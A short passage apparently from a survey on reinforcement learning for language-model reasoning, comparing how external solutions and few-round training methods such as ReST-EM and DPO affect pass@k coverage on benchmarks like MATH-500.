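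The limit on pass@1 doesn't apply when solutions come from outside the model. STaR gives the model the answer as a hint, and Pang and colleagues added human-written solutions to GSM8K. Solutions from a stronger model can also help. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every $k$ they plotted. But outside solutions don't always widen coverage. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on DeepSeek-V3's solutions, its pass@8 on MATH-500 didn't change.

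The fitted ceilings, the two phases in *Ring-Zero* and the steady loss of coverage over 450 steps all come from online reinforcement learning. For methods with a few rounds, the direct evidence is mixed. Pass@k rose under ReST-EM, stayed flat on MATH-500 after one round of DPO, and did not fall in Song and colleagues' runs with correct answers as the judge. In Zeng and colleagues' nine-round run, it rose and later declined. These results are consistent with models losing coverage mainly late in training, as in Yue and colleagues' run, but the models and methods differ too much to confirm this.
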